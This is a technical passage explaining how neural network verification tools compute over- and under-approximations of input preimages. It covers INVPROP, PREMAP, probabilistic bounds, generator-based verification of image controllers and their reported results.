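An over-approximation contains every input that leads to the specified outputs, and possibly others, so it can prove that an input never leads to them. If a drone's starting position lies outside an over-approximation of the positions that lead to a crash, the drone will not crash. An under-approximation contains only inputs that lead to the specified outputs, but possibly not all of them. It can prove that a network handles at least a certain share of inputs correctly. An under-approximation of the crash positions can't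 prove that a starting position is safe, because it might leave out some positions that lead to a crash.

The single ReLU unit shows how software calculates both. Suppose x1 and x2 range from 0 to 4 and the analyst wants to know which inputs give an output of at least 2. The true answer is the triangle where x1 − x2 is at least 2, which has an area of 2. Write z for x1 − x2, which ranges from −4 to 4. The bend in max(0, z) makes calculations difficult in a large network, so the software replaces it with two straight lines:

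αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ 2 + z/2

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The output can reach 2 only if the upper line does, which requires z ≥ 0. This gives an over-approximation with an area of 8. The output certainly reaches 2 if the lower line does. With α = 0.8, this happens when z ≥ 2.5, which gives an under-approximation with an area of 1.125.

Both approximations can be improved. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) feeds the first result back into the calculation. Once that result shows that z is at least 0, the unit must be on, so the upper line can be replaced with z itself. The over-approximation then shrinks to the true triangle. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) improves the lower line by adjusting α, and splits the inputs into smaller regions where fewer units can switch on or off.

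### Control tasks, network sizes and run times

Kotha and colleagues tested their method, INVPROP, on a controller with layers of 12, 7 and 2 units that steers an object described by its position and speed. They worked backwards from an obstacle to find every state that would lead to it within ten steps. Their over-approximation had 1.46 times the volume of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. An earlier method took 43 seconds and produced a region with 4,021 times the true volume, which would have ruled out many safe states.

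INVPROP took 214 seconds on a drone network with six inputs and layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 units. Its region was more than 200 times smaller than the best one from the earlier method. The researchers also examined a classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar inputs. Calculating which inputs it would accept as familiar took 12 seconds and gave a region only 14% larger than the true one.

The paper also reports results for an object detector with 167,000 units, but these concern small changes to individual images. Existing software could handle 48 of the 116 difficult cases, and INVPROP helped to verify 6 more. It did not calculate the full set of images that the detector treats alike.

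Zhang and colleagues' under-approximations span a wider range of tasks. Coverage in the table is the estimated share of the true set that the under-approximation contains.

| Task | Hidden layers × units | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | 1 × 20 | 95.7% | 1.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 × 21 | 91.0% | 11 s |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 2 × 64 | 76.5% | 27 s |
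| Lunarlander (landing a spacecraft) | 2 × 64 | 75.0% | 135 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (flying in formation) | 2 × 256 | 57.6% | 1,267 s |
| MNIST, every pixel changed by up to 0.08 | 6 × 100 | 75.1% | 306 s |
| MNIST, every pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 6 × 100 | 16.5% | 507 s |

(The three tasks in the middle show the largest input region tested. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1.)

The exact calculation took 3,111 seconds for vehicle parking and 6,363 for collision avoidance, and could not handle the larger controllers. But the approximation can fail suddenly. In the last two rows, a slightly larger change to the pixels reduced coverage from 75% to 17%, even with more computing time.

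*PREMAP* (2024), an extension of this work, calculates both kinds of approximation. For vehicle parking, each took about a second. The under-approximations covered 92% to 96% of the true set, and the over-approximations were 6% to 10% too large. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) adds support for convolutional networks. Verification software can also use preimages internally. The tool in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) repeatedly narrows down the inputs that could lead to an unsafe output, so it has fewer cases to check.

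### What the proofs cover

A proof covers every input in its region, including inputs a sampler would almost never produce. However, most of the inputs in a region may be unrealistic. Most inputs in the MNIST regions are a digit with random static on top, so 75% coverage does not mean that the network correctly reads 75% of the ways people write that digit. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* lets the analyst weight some inputs more than others, which helps if the analyst can specify how common each input is.

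Zhang and colleagues estimate coverage from random points, and they warn that it is not a formal guarantee. For changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, their method reached 100% estimated coverage on an MNIST network in 3 seconds, while a leading verifier could not decide within 267 seconds whether the network would always be right. To prove that a network handles a given share of inputs correctly, they calculate the exact volume of the under-approximation once the estimate is high enough.

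Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accept a statistical guarantee because calculating exact bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Their method uses decision trees to propose regions of inputs, then tests them with fresh samples. It gives high-confidence bounds on how many of a region's inputs have the desired output, and on how much of the full set of such inputs the regions cover.

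Images pose a more basic problem, because someone has to describe the harmful inputs mathematically. This is easy for an obstacle, which occupies known coordinates, but nobody can write a formula for every chest X-ray with a faint line at the edge of the lung. An over-approximation of the X-rays labelled "healthy" would therefore be of little use, because the software could not check whether it included X-rays of sick patients. Robustness proofs avoid this problem by assuming that small changes never alter the right answer, but that assumption was false for many of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

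For now, an analyst has to choose between a proof about a network with a few hundred units and a statistical estimate for a network of realistic size.

### Searching a generator's codes instead of pixels

Some researchers are trying to get proofs about realistic images by including a generator in the network they verify. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder D to a controller F:

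H(z) = F(D(z))

The software then checks a region of short codes z instead of a region of images with thousands of pixels. Each code stands for an image that the decoder can produce, so the proof doesn't have to cover random static.

In the house model, a generator might turn any number t from 0 to 3 into the house (t, 3 − t, 5). The subject model gives (3, 5) for every such house, which one line of algebra proves. At t = 3 there is no bedroom downstairs, so the family of plausible houses covered by this proof includes a harmful case.

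*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) shows how software could find such families automatically. The method searches for a box of codes whose outputs all provably meet a given requirement, then expands the box as long as the proof holds. If the requirement were that the subject model's representation stays within a small distance of h, every image generated from the box would belong to the invariant set, though the box might miss other members that the generator can draw. A radiologist could then look at images from the far corners of the box.

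A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) comes close to testing for excessive invariance. A generator network takes a distance and four random numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network uses the picture to estimate the distance. The verification software must prove that, for a small range of inputs, the estimate stays within a slightly larger range around the same centre.

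Suppose it proved this for every distance, with ranges of 1 metre either side for the input and 1.5 for the estimate. The estimate would then never be more than 2.5 metres from the requested distance, so two scenes whose requested distances differ by more than 5 metres could not get the same estimate. That would guarantee the absence of one excessive invariance. But the benchmark checks only small ranges one at a time, and the guarantee would depend on the generator drawing the vehicle at the requested distance. It would also not cover fog if the four random numbers never produce fog.

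This would be difficult to extend to the diffusion models that produce the most realistic samples. Many of them start from noise as large as the image, so there is no short code to search. The software would also have to analyse all the denoising steps together as one very deep network. In INVPROP, the time needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the depth, so a chain of 100 denoising steps would take roughly 10,000 times as long as one.
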